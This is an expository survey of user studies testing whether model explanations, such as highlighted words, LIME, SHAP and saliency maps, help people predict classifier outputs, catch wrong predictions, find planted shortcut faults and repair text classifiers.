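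Participants' written comments about their predictions help to explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the altered question, but were little use when the edit changed a condition they didn't mention. Sometimes they misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction. An auditor who can run the model on the altered question doesn't need to rely on such inferences.

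### Editing hotel reviews with and without highlights

Highlights might help people choose which words to edit, even if they don't let people predict the output. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* with 173 Mechanical Turk workers and two classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The linear classifier was right 87.8% of the time, and the one built on BERT was right 89.8% of the time. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so participants had few ideas of their own about which words should matter.

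Each participant worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes, with a test review after every two practice reviews. They first guessed the classifier's prediction, then had three minutes to edit the review to change that prediction or lower the classifier's confidence in it. The new prediction and confidence appeared as they typed. During practice, most groups also saw highlights that changed with each edit. Nobody saw highlights on the test reviews, so the test measured what people had learned.

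The edits had to preserve the guest's experience. Participants could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't add that the staff was unfriendly. The researchers discarded submissions that changed too much of the text and read the rest to enforce the rule.

Participants were split into seven groups of about 25. Two groups, one for each classifier, saw no explanations. Another group saw highlights based on the linear model's weights. For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from integrated gradients. The last two groups saw highlights based on the weights of an imitator, a linear model that the researchers had trained to copy BERT's predictions on 13,700 other hotel reviews. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One of these two groups also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

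| Classifier and help during practice | Correct guesses of the prediction | Test reviews with a changed prediction | Average fall in confidence on test reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no help | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, no help | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
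| BERT, imitator's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT, imitator's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation clearly improved participants' guesses, which were only slightly better than chance. Participants guessed about each review before seeing its highlights, so the highlighted words could not reveal the answer, unlike in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's experiment.

The linear model's weights helped a great deal while people could see them. During practice, participants changed 36.7% of the model's predictions with the weights and 8.2% without them. On the test reviews, the advantage was only about 3 points of confidence. Arora and colleagues describe this gain as significant at the 5% level in their text, but in their table of estimates it is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.0.

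For BERT, LIME highlights did not help at any stage. Integrated gradients helped during practice, when people changed 23.6% of predictions instead of 15.0%, but not on the test reviews. The imitator's weights alone gave an uncertain gain on the test, but the gain was clear when the word list was added, with confidence falling 14.3 points more than without help (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9).

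People failed with LIME even though they used its highlights; 67% of their first substitutions replaced a word among the 20% most strongly highlighted, more than in any other group. But editing the words LIME highlighted reduced BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitator.

The experiment doesn't establish why global weights worked better. One plausible reason is that the imitator's weights summarise BERT's behaviour over thousands of reviews, so they favour words that have a similar effect in many contexts. A local highlight concerns one review, and its words may not appear in the next one or may have a different effect there. Another plausible reason is that the word list included words that were not in the review, so it could suggest what to add, while a highlight can only suggest what to delete or replace. Participants with the list used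 it in about one edit in five, and 18% of the words they inserted on test reviews came from it, although they could no longer see it.

These participants edited both correctly and incorrectly classified texts, and were not looking for the cause of an error. They could change many words at once, so a successful edit did not show which change had worked. The results suggest that an auditor should start with a list of words that matter across the whole dataset, then test them one at a time.

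### How many queries an auditor needs

Arora and colleagues' participants tried an average of 7.5 edits per review. An outside auditor may have to pay for every query or work within a query limit. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) works out how many queries explanations could save an auditor who cannot see the model. The auditor sends inputs to the model's owner, who returns a label and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that some two inputs differ only in that feature and get different labels.

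Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of this kind. If the classifier gives the two texts different labels in a fraction ε of all pairs, the chance that none of n random pairs shows the effect is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, the auditor needs 299 pairs to bring that chance below 5%.

A counterfactual explanation can reduce this to a single query. In XAudit, such an explanation is the closest input x′ that gets a different label from x. For a linear classifier, the shortest way to the other label is straight across the boundary between the labels, and that direction is given by the weights w:

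x − x′ = c × w

Here c is a nonzero number. The classifier is sensitive to every feature that differs between x and x′ and ignores the rest, because their weights must be zero.

For example, the linear model of the puppy comment gives "stupid" a weight of 2.4, "menace" 0.9 and "adorable" −1.1. The nearest point on the boundary has 0.63 of a "stupid", 0.86 of a "menace" and 1.17 of an "adorable". It still has one "dog", since that word has no weight. One query thus reveals which words matter, but nobody could write the comment it returns. The result depends on features that can take any value, such as income, so it does not carry over directly to whole words.

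Anchors, which are regions around an input where all, or nearly all, inputs get the same label, are less reliable. In the worst case, an anchor adds no information beyond the label itself. A truthful owner could return only multiples of the input, such as the same features doubled or halved, which a linear classifier without a constant term must label the same anyway. The number of queries then grows roughly in proportion to d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of features, as it does for a standard method without explanations. Typical anchors did better in experiments. On an income dataset, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate the model's weights equally well.

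Yadav and colleagues assume that the owner tells the truth, that the auditor knows the type of model, and that the explanations are exact. If the owner might lie about anchors, the auditor would do better to ignore them and test random pairs, because checking anchors takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, compared with 1/ε for testing pairs.

The single-query result also fails for neural networks, where the nearest counterfactual may leave a word unchanged even though the word matters in other texts. An auditor who finds that a classifier is sensitive to a word still has to find out whether the word caused the error, since a toxicity classifier, for example, should be sensitive to "stupid" in some comments.

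## Noticing that a single prediction is wrong

A moderator who has to accept or reject a single prediction doesn't know the correct label and rarely has time to edit the comment and run the classifier again. Researchers test whether highlighted words improve that decision by showing people a mix of right and wrong predictions, with and without highlights, and comparing their answers with the correct labels, which only the researchers know.

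### An experiment with toxic comments

In 2018, Carton and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with a task similar to the moderator's. They first asked 108 workers whether they personally found Wikipedia comments toxic. There were 96 comments, and 54 workers rated each one. The researchers then sorted the comments into four categories by the share of raters who found them toxic: up to 25%, 25% to 50%, 50% to 75%, and over 75%. Another 480 workers then each guessed the categories of 48 comments.

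The model consisted of two recurrent neural networks, an older design than BERT. The first selected passages from a comment, and the second predicted the toxicity score from those passages alone. The highlights showed all the text the second network received, so a poor result is unlikely to be due to unfaithful highlights. The model usually highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless.

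This model classifies 86% of ordinary Wikipedia comments correctly. Carton and colleagues chose comments on which it would be right only half the time, so that people would have many mistakes to catch. It was right on 37.5% of them according to the new ratings. The instructions warned workers that the model was "not entirely reliable".

Each worker used one of six screens, with 80 workers per screen. Full highlights marked every passage the model had selected, and partial highlights marked only the passage that best supported the prediction. Keyword highlights marked words with large weights in a separate linear classifier, regardless of context.

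| What workers saw with the comment | Right category | Too low | Too high | Agreed with the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 51.9% | 10.65 |
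| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 9.88 |

The paper calls the "too low" and "too high" columns false negative and false positive rates. Together with accuracy they add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all answers.

Adding full highlights to the prediction made almost no difference to workers' accuracy (52.5% without them and 52.4% with them). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Seeing the prediction made workers agree with the model more often, so their accuracy rose on comments the model had classified correctly and fell on those it had misclassified. Highlights did not significantly change this effect.

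Highlights did affect which mistakes people made. When people saw highlights without a prediction, 35.3% of their guesses were too low, compared with 27.6% when they saw the plain comment (p = 0.004), and 13.3% were too high, compared with 17.9% (p = 0.03). Carton and colleagues suggest that readers focus on the red passages and neglect the unmarked text, which may also contain abuse. Workers with highlights tended to question predictions that a comment was toxic more, and predictions that it was harmless less, although harmless predictions usually came with no red passages.

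Copying the model would not explain this pattern. The model's guesses were too high 22.9% of the time, more often than unaided workers' guesses, so copying them should have increased both kinds of error. But when workers could already see the model's prediction, adding highlights changed the mix of errors less, and the change was not significant.

If the account is right, highlights would tend to help with the puppy comment, where the reader can look at "stupid" and dismiss it. But they would make it easier to overlook a veiled insult that the model left unmarked. A site mainly concerned with missed abuse might therefore do better without highlights, as Carton and colleagues acknowledge.

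The keyword highlights came from a different classifier and did not necessarily match the prediction, yet workers did about as well with them as with the full highlights. Seeing what the model itself had used apparently helped them little. This comparison is not very sensitive, though, because about half the comments had little or no highlighting in any version. Carton and colleagues also suspect that finding the offensive words was not the hard part of the task. Workers had to guess how many other people would object to those words, and highlighting does not help with that.

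Some features of the experiment may have made the highlights less useful. Words were either marked in one shade of red or left unmarked. There was no second colour for words that made a comment seem harmless, so the highlights could not have shown "adorable" as counting against the label. The workers also lacked a moderator's training and context, and they saw far more toxic comments and model errors than a moderator normally would, which may have made them more sceptical of the model.

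### When persuasion looks like help

Overreliance is easy to express as a rate:

overreliance rate = wrong predictions accepted / wrong predictions shown

The rate is only informative alongside the share of correct predictions that people accept. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* that a person who agrees with a wrong prediction may have made the same mistake independently. Researchers can allow for this by asking people for an answer before showing them the prediction, then counting how many switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

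People can rely too much on a model even when it gives no explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which 16 people each answered three questions with the help of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people's final answers matched that wrong answer in 9 of them.

An explanation that increases overreliance can appear to help if the model is better at the task than the person. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 comments and a moderator working alone is right about 75. A meaningless green tick that persuaded the moderator to accept every prediction would raise their accuracy from 75% to 90%, but they would catch none of the ten errors. An experimenter who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the tick was an excellent explanation. Carton and colleagues ruled out this effect by choosing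 comments on which the model did worse than people.

The problem also arises with real highlights. *HoT* (2025) tests highlighted chain of thought, in which a language model marks the key facts in a question and the places where its worked answer uses them. The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, allowing up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Each student saw either highlighted answers or ordinary worked answers.

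Students with highlights averaged 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 seconds for students without them. The students with highlights accepted more of the right answers (84% compared with 79%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (55% compared with 72%). Accuracy varied widely between students, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

At these rates, highlights would raise readers' overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, readers' accuracy would be about 82% with highlights and 78% without. *HoT* makes the same kind of estimate, also in the highlights' favour. But someone who accepted every answer unread would be right 90% of the time. Readers with highlights would also miss 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%, so the highlights in this experiment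 were a hindrance for an auditor whose job is to catch errors.

### Highlights by people and by machines

People might do better if the highlights were more sensible. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested this in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, using questions that a version of BERT had answered by picking out phrases from short encyclopedia passages. For example, when asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death, BERT chose "founder of the Yuan dynasty" instead of the right answer, "Khagan".

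The researchers compared highlights computed by two methods, integrated gradients and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, with highlights that people had made to explain their own answers. Participants saw the human highlights with those people's answers. One control screen marked only the answer, and another had no marks. For each computed method, the researchers showed only the 15 highest-scoring words, about as many as people had marked on average. Each participant judged eight answers without knowing that half were wrong.

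| Highlights | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| The answer only | 72% |
| Made by people | 72% |
| Relevance propagation | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 81% |

The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.28), but with only 15 or 16 people per screen, the experiment could not have detected small effects. Whether an answer was right affected how accurately participants judged it far more than the kind of highlight did. Across all the screens, including some with written explanations, the 136 participants accepted 95% of the right answers but rejected only 52% of the wrong ones.

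Participants rated highlights made by people as more helpful than those from integrated gradients, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, but they were no more accurate with them. Participants who trusted the AI system more tended to judge fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38), partly because the study was designed so that half the answers were wrong, which favored those who distrusted the system.

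Pafla and colleagues suggest that people judge a highlight by whether it marks the words they would have marked themselves, a tendency they call explanation confirmation bias. If so, a plausible highlight may reassure people about a wrong answer, and a confusing one may make them read more carefully. Participants spent longer with highlights from integrated gradients than with highlights made by people, which fits this idea but doesn't show that the extra time improved their judgments.

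### True and false news

In the master's thesis *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) asked 70 adults to judge whether 25 short news items were true or fake, both before and after seeing a classifier's prediction. The classifier, built on RoBERTa, was wrong about 10 of the items, a deliberately high proportion.

Each person saw five items on each of five screens. One screen had no AI advice, and another showed only the prediction and its score. A third added Shapley highlights, with one colour for words that pointed to "fake" and another for those that pointed to "true". The fourth let people click to reveal the 24 strongest highlights three at a time. The fifth added a warning that the model might fail on satire, ambiguous wording or unfamiliar events.

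| Screen | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final answer matched a wrong prediction | Right at first, then switched to the wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 74.9% | 70.6% | 85 of 140 | 45 of about 100 |
| All highlights at once | 75.4% | 70.0% | 86 of 140 | 46 of 100 |
| Highlights in steps | 74.0% | 73.1% | 82 of 140 | 31 of 87 |
| Highlights in steps, with warning | 73.4% | 71.7% | 73 of 140 | 38 of 100 |

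The last column is calculated from Yao's counts. Almost half the people who had correctly disagreed with a wrong prediction changed their answer to match it, and showing all the highlights at once made no visible difference. For one false item about Canadian rules on personal data, which the classifier had labelled true, the share of correct answers fell from 51% to 27% across all the screens.

Seeing static highlights with the prediction raised people's confidence by 8.1 points out of 100, compared with 5.1 for the prediction alone. People also spent longer on the advice screen when it included highlights. The median time was 2.6 seconds with only the prediction, 4.0 with static highlights and 7.8 with highlights shown in steps.

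Fewer people switched to a wrong prediction when highlights were revealed gradually than when they were static, but the difference could be due to chance. In Yao's statistical model, the odds of switching with gradual highlights were 0.71 times the odds with static ones (95% interval 0.40 to 1.27). People also took longer with the gradual version, so any benefit may have come from the extra time rather than the order of the highlights.

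Highlights can increase trust even when the people who mark them know the right answer. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) highlighted passages in eight news items by hand, marking evidence about truthfulness in yellow and emotional language in cyan. They asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to rate the items, first alone and then with a rating from a simulated AI system. One version showed only the rating, another added the highlights and a readability score, and a third added a written explanation instead.

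With the system's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while the journalists' rose only from 88% to 89%. The system alone scored 75%, so the crowdworkers and the system did better together than either did alone, as Carton and colleagues had hoped. But the system's errors were unusually easy to catch, because the two items it rated wrongly were ones the researchers had chosen for being clearly true or clearly fake.

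Schmitt and colleagues credit the written explanations, rather than the highlights, with making crowdworkers more accurate. Crowdworkers trusted the system more with highlights than with the rating alone, but remained significantly less accurate than journalists. The researchers also warn of blind trust, because crowdworkers followed the system's two wrong ratings more often than journalists did. That comparison is between crowdworkers and journalists, so it doesn't show that highlights made anyone trust a wrong rating more.

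*AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that inline highlights had no significant effect on people's overreliance on wrong advice in a tutoring task (p = 0.48).

### Legal claims and professional readers

Professionals might use highlights better than crowdworkers do. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave people with legal or administrative training up to seven minutes to decide whether a confidentiality agreement supported a claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. Participants could see the prediction and confidence of Flan-T5, a language model with three billion parameters.

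Highlights gave no clear advantage over showing the prediction and confidence alone. When the model was right, participants were right 87% of the time with highlights and 84% on the closest comparable screen without them. When the model was wrong, they were right 15% of the time with highlights and 27% without. The last two percentages are consistent with 4 of 27 cases and 7 of 26, so the apparent harm may be due to chance. On every screen, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone.

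In a follow-up, the researchers told 43 participants that the model had probably made a mistake. Some still found the highlights useful for locating the relevant part of a long agreement. The model had apparently used the right evidence but produced the wrong classification. This is another way a wrong prediction can have a sensible highlight, and readers who check only whether the highlighted text is relevant will accept the prediction.

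The researchers also tested whether other language models could identify Flan-T5's mistakes. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, caught 17.5% of them without highlights and 15% with highlights. A version of Llama 2 trained for the task caught 10% without highlights and 5% with them. Judging by the percentages, the test probably included about 40 mistakes, so these drops amount to only one or two cases. Still, the highlights did not help either model catch more mistakes.

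### Highlights designed to reveal the answer

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) examined what happens when highlights are as informative as possible. Their participants had experience with machine learning and chose, for each photograph, which of two models was more likely to classify it correctly. Both models were supposed to detect buses and trains, but the researchers had trained one on mislabelled photographs, so it reacted to cars, vans and trucks.

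Some participants saw highlights from two standard methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. Others saw artificial "oracle" highlights, which the researchers had drawn by simple rules so that most photographs with the same correct choice had the same pattern of marks. Anyone who worked out the pattern could answer most of the questions.

Participants chose correctly 67.8% of the time without highlights and 75.6% with the oracle highlights (p = 0.25). With SmoothGrad, accuracy was 80.0% when people saw the highlights only in practice but 48.9% when they also saw them in the test. Neither result was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In a second task, people predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's answer. Their accuracy was 56.9% without highlights and 68.1% with the oracle highlights, but this difference was also not significant.

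The percentages are consistent with only six people per group, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit. Participants interpreted the oracle highlights in widely varying ways, which shows that people don't automatically read highlights as their designers intend. Of those who saw these highlights, 42% correctly described one model's confusion over cars, compared with 17% of people without highlights, but they did not choose significantly better.

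Ordinary highlights may also have distracted people from a simple pattern. In the blurring task, blurring a photograph did not change the model's answer if the model had found no bus or train in it. Of the people without highlights, 83% mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had highlights for every photograph focused on reading each one instead of comparing examples.

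### What highlights can save or improve

The clearest benefit of highlights in Carton and colleagues' experiment was speed. Showing workers a prediction added 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding full highlights removed this delay, saving 1.9 seconds per comment (p = 0.03) with no measurable loss of overall accuracy. Over 10,000 comments, that is more than five hours. But workers were about as fast and slightly more accurate without any help from the model, so the saving matters mainly to a service that has another reason to show predictions.

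Highlights do not always save time. Yao's participants read the item and answered before they saw any highlights, so the highlights could only add to their work. The students in the *HoT* experiment saved 15 seconds per answer but missed more errors, and they may have needed some of that time for checking.

Accuracy rose in an experiment where highlights marked suspected errors rather than influential words. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, gave 12 people answers that GPT-5 had written about fictional company documents. The researchers had GPT-5 insert false or unsupported statements into some of the answers. Participants used each answer to complete three multiple-choice questions and could check it against the original documents.

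GPT-5 also checked for errors by comparing each sentence with the documents and labelling it as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. Participants answered 78.1% of the questions correctly without highlights, 84.4% with suspicious sentences highlighted in one colour, and 87.5% with separate colours for contradicted and unverifiable sentences. The gain from highlights was statistically clear, but the further gain from the second colour was not.

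These highlights help indicate whether a statement is correct, because the detector checks it against the source. Token attributions are produced without such a check. The highlights are also reliable only to the extent that the detector is accurate. In this experiment it labelled 96.5% of sentences correctly, but the same model had created the errors, and the documents contained the answers. A toxicity classifier has no source document to check a comment against.

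Kamei and colleagues deliberately put wrong marks on 10 of 20 further answers. Participants got 78.6% of the questions right on those answers and 90.0% on the others (p = 0.04). The two sets had different questions and everyone saw them last, so the wrong marks may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the general pattern of people following the cues they see.

### Showing people errors first

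A moderator might be more careful after seeing the classifier make mistakes. Bracamonte, Hidano and Kiyomoto (2022), in *Effect of Errors on the Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, showed 289 crowdworkers four predictions, with LIME highlights, from a film-review classifier that was right 89% of the time overall. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, two or four wrong predictions, each marked on the screen as an error.

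People who saw errors trusted the classifier less and were less willing to recommend it, and the effect was strongest when all four predictions were wrong. In a second experiment, 277 people compared two classifiers. Errors in the examples lowered trust in both but did not significantly affect which one people chose. A repeated oddity in the highlights did affect their choice, but this finding matters more for finding a defective model than for judging one prediction. In a third experiment, with 57 people, those who saw only wrong predictions cited highlighted words more often than overall accuracy as the reason for their choice.

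Errors therefore make people more suspicious of a classifier, and may make them examine its highlights more closely. But Bracamonte and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge new predictions afterwards, so the experiments don't show that suspicious people catch more mistakes. The suspicion may also be excessive, because four randomly chosen predictions from a classifier that is right 89% of the time would all be wrong only about once in 7,000 tries.

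Suspicion is useful only if it makes people more likely to reject wrong predictions than right ones. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and a wary moderator rejects an extra 5% of its predictions at random. For every 1,000 comments, the moderator would catch 5 more errors but also reject 45 more correct predictions.

The warning in Yao's experiment did not clearly make people more suspicious of wrong predictions either. Of those who were right at first, 38% switched to the wrong answer with the warning and 36% without it. Final answers matched wrong predictions less often with the warning (73 of 140 cases, compared with 82 without it), but people in the warning condition had already disagreed with more of those predictions before the warning appeared.

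## Finding the fault behind a group of errors

A moderator deals with one prediction at a time, but the people who maintain a classifier want to know whether many of its errors share a cause. Highlights might help them, because a systematic fault could cause the same odd word to be strongly highlighted in many texts. To test this, researchers train a model with a defect they chose, show people its predictions and explanations, and check whether they find the defect. An ordinary classifier wouldn't work for this test because nobody has a complete list of its faults.

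### Planting a fault

The planted defect is usually a spurious correlation, or shortcut, like the ones Ravuru and Srivastava tested for. A researcher could plant one in a toxicity classifier by deleting most of the harmless comments containing "stupid" from its training data. Idahl and colleagues describe such a fault with two numbers. Productivity is the share of texts containing the word that have the word's most common label, and coverage is the share of all texts that contain the word. If 300 of the 10,000 remaining comments contain "stupid" and 285 of those are toxic, productivity is 95% and coverage is 3%. When either number is low, learning the word does little to improve a model's predictions.

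A model may also ignore the planted word because other clues are easier to learn, so the researcher has to check that it learned the fault. Idahl and colleagues tested their film-review classifier, which was trained without negative examples containing "movie", on ordinary sentences with that word. Its performance fell to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

The fault should also look natural, or people will find it without using a model explanation. An earlier experiment inserted "text" into every positive film review and "video" into every negative one. This produced sentences such as "the performances take text the movie to a higher level", and a reader would notice the inserted words after only a few of them.

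The outcome also depends on which of Idahl and colleagues' four tasks people do. People are unlikely to name the model's wrong reason by luck, but guessing between a faulty model and a sound one will be right half the time. People can also improve a model by deleting suspicious words without working out what was wrong with it. Attributions seem poorly suited to the fourth task, finding corrupted training examples. In the mislabelling test in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, an image's saliency maps for the right and wrong labels had similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical.

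### Naming the fault

The best-known success is an image experiment that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and every wolf but no husky was pictured in snow. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME highlights.

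| Students who | Before highlights | After highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The highlights probably caused much of this change, but no students saw the photographs a second time without them, and being asked the same question twice may have made students look harder. The conditions also made the fault easier to find. Snow is easy to see and obviously has nothing to do with an animal's species, and the researchers had included both kinds of error among just ten photographs, whereas an auditor with thousands would have to find those errors first.

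Professionals did much worse with less obvious faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a table of census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five of them had SHAP scores for the model. The other six had a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, so each effect can be plotted as a curve. The researchers had altered the data to include faults that data scientists had described in earlier interviews.

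| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Set the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners, then asked how age relates to income | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different job labels, then asked how type of employer relates to income | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education in two forms, then asked how each relates to income | 3 of 11 |
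| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into broad bands, then asked how hours relate to income | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the variation. Almost everyone noticed the outdated data, but the question about it nearly stated the problem. The questions about age, employer, education and hours only pointed to the right feature, and most people still missed the fault. The false ages, for instance, made the model's predictions spike at 38.

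Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and concluded that people trusted the tools too much, partly because the tools were publicly available. Participants leaned towards deploying a model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them nonsensical explanations, though experienced data scientists did so less. Everyone in the smaller study had a tool, so the counts don't show whether people would have found fewer faults without one.

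### Choosing or rejecting a model

People can be good at choosing the better of two models without being able to name a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with classifiers that separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One classifier learned from the original messages, which contain names and header text that give away the answer, and the other learned from a cleaned version. The first was more accurate on test messages from the same source (94.0% compared with 88.6%), so anyone relying on test accuracy would have chosen it, but it was less accurate on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% compared with 69.0%).

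Mechanical Turk workers saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with up to six words marked in each. They were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on these messages without noticing the problem, so the marked words probably helped.

The choice of messages mattered as well. In some versions of the experiment, a program picked them at random. In others, it first gave each word j an importance

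Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is the word's score in message i. It then chose messages one at a time, each time taking the one that added the most importance from words not yet shown. Workers chose better with these messages than with random ones.

This method gives a quick overview, but it could make a repeated fault harder to recognise. Once the program has shown one review with "movie" highlighted, that word no longer counts in favour of showing another. A reader who sees the odd highlight only once may dismiss it as noise.

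Someone judging a single model has nothing to compare it with. In the human study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs with predicted labels and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The maps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. The table gives the median ratings.

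| Model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted defect | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels. They also rejected a model whose top layer the researchers had reset, and one that had to classify breeds it had never seen. In all three cases, they relied mostly on the wrong predicted labels and paid little attention to the maps.

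The background fault was the one the maps should have exposed. Most participants reported that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended the model. Asking participants only what the map highlighted would therefore have produced a better result than asking whether they would recommend the model.

The paper suggests that people may have relied on the labels because they could recognise the dogs themselves. They might depend more on the maps if they were judging something unfamiliar, such as X-rays. Everyone saw maps, so it is unclear how much the maps contributed to the lower ratings for the background model.

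### Repairing a model without a diagnosis

The most encouraging results come from experiments in which people didn't have to name a fault or judge a whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten Mechanical Turk workers ten-word explanations of how the worse of their two religion classifiers had classified ten messages. The workers marked words they thought the classifier should not use. For each worker, the researchers deleted the marked words from the training data and trained a new classifier. Five new people then reviewed each of these ten classifiers, producing 50 more, and another five reviewed each of those, producing 250.

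On average, accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers did not know about that test. Each round took a worker an average of 3.6 minutes. Over three rounds, workers removed about 200 words when the messages were chosen by the importance formula, compared with 157 when they were chosen at random. The classifiers also improved more with the formula.

Deleting words is a crude repair for a neural network, which can learn combinations of words. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, let people switch off parts of the network instead. They used convolutional networks, an older design that looks for short phrases. Each network had 30 features, and each feature responded to phrases of two, three or four words. The procedure has four steps:

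1. For each feature, a program collects the training phrases that activate it and displays them as a word cloud, with stronger phrases in larger type.
2. Ten Mechanical Turk workers say which label the cloud suggests, or that it could be either.
3. If the majority answer doesn't match the label that the network uses the feature to support, the program switches the feature off.
4. The program retrains the network's last layer with the remaining features.

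The researchers trained one network to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, and it often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. They trained another to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. They measured the first network's bias by how much the error rates for women and men differed from the overall error rate, and the second network's performance by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. All figures are averages over three networks.

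| Measure | Features switched off | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or nurse: gap in false positives | 11.3 of 30 | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Surgeon or nurse: gap in false negatives | 11.3 of 30 | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Religion: macro F1 on similar messages | 14.3 of 30 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Religion: macro F1 on web pages | 14.3 of 30 | 0.731 | 0.799 |

The religion classifier got slightly worse on messages like those it was trained on but clearly better on web pages. Many of its features for atheism had responded to names such as Keith and Gregg, which were common in the original messages and useless elsewhere. The workers could identify these features without being warned about names, because they only had to recognise that a word cloud full of names has nothing to do with atheism.

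The same procedure failed on a classifier for abusive language that tended to label harmless texts about women as abusive. Switching off the 12 features that workers had rejected made the gender bias worse. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which combine an insult with a reference to women. Workers matched the word clouds for these features to the abusive label, so the features stayed on.

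The repair worked only after someone had named the fault and turned it into a rule. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked one annotator to switch off every feature with prominent gender words, whatever else it detected. This removed 18 of the 30 features and reduced the bias on all but one measure, but it also lowered macro F1 by 4% on one dataset and 1% on the other.

The method also becomes laborious with larger models. BERT's standard version has 768 features just before its output, and a single feature can combine useful and harmful patterns. The results were less promising with recurrent networks, for which the researchers had to build the word clouds differently.

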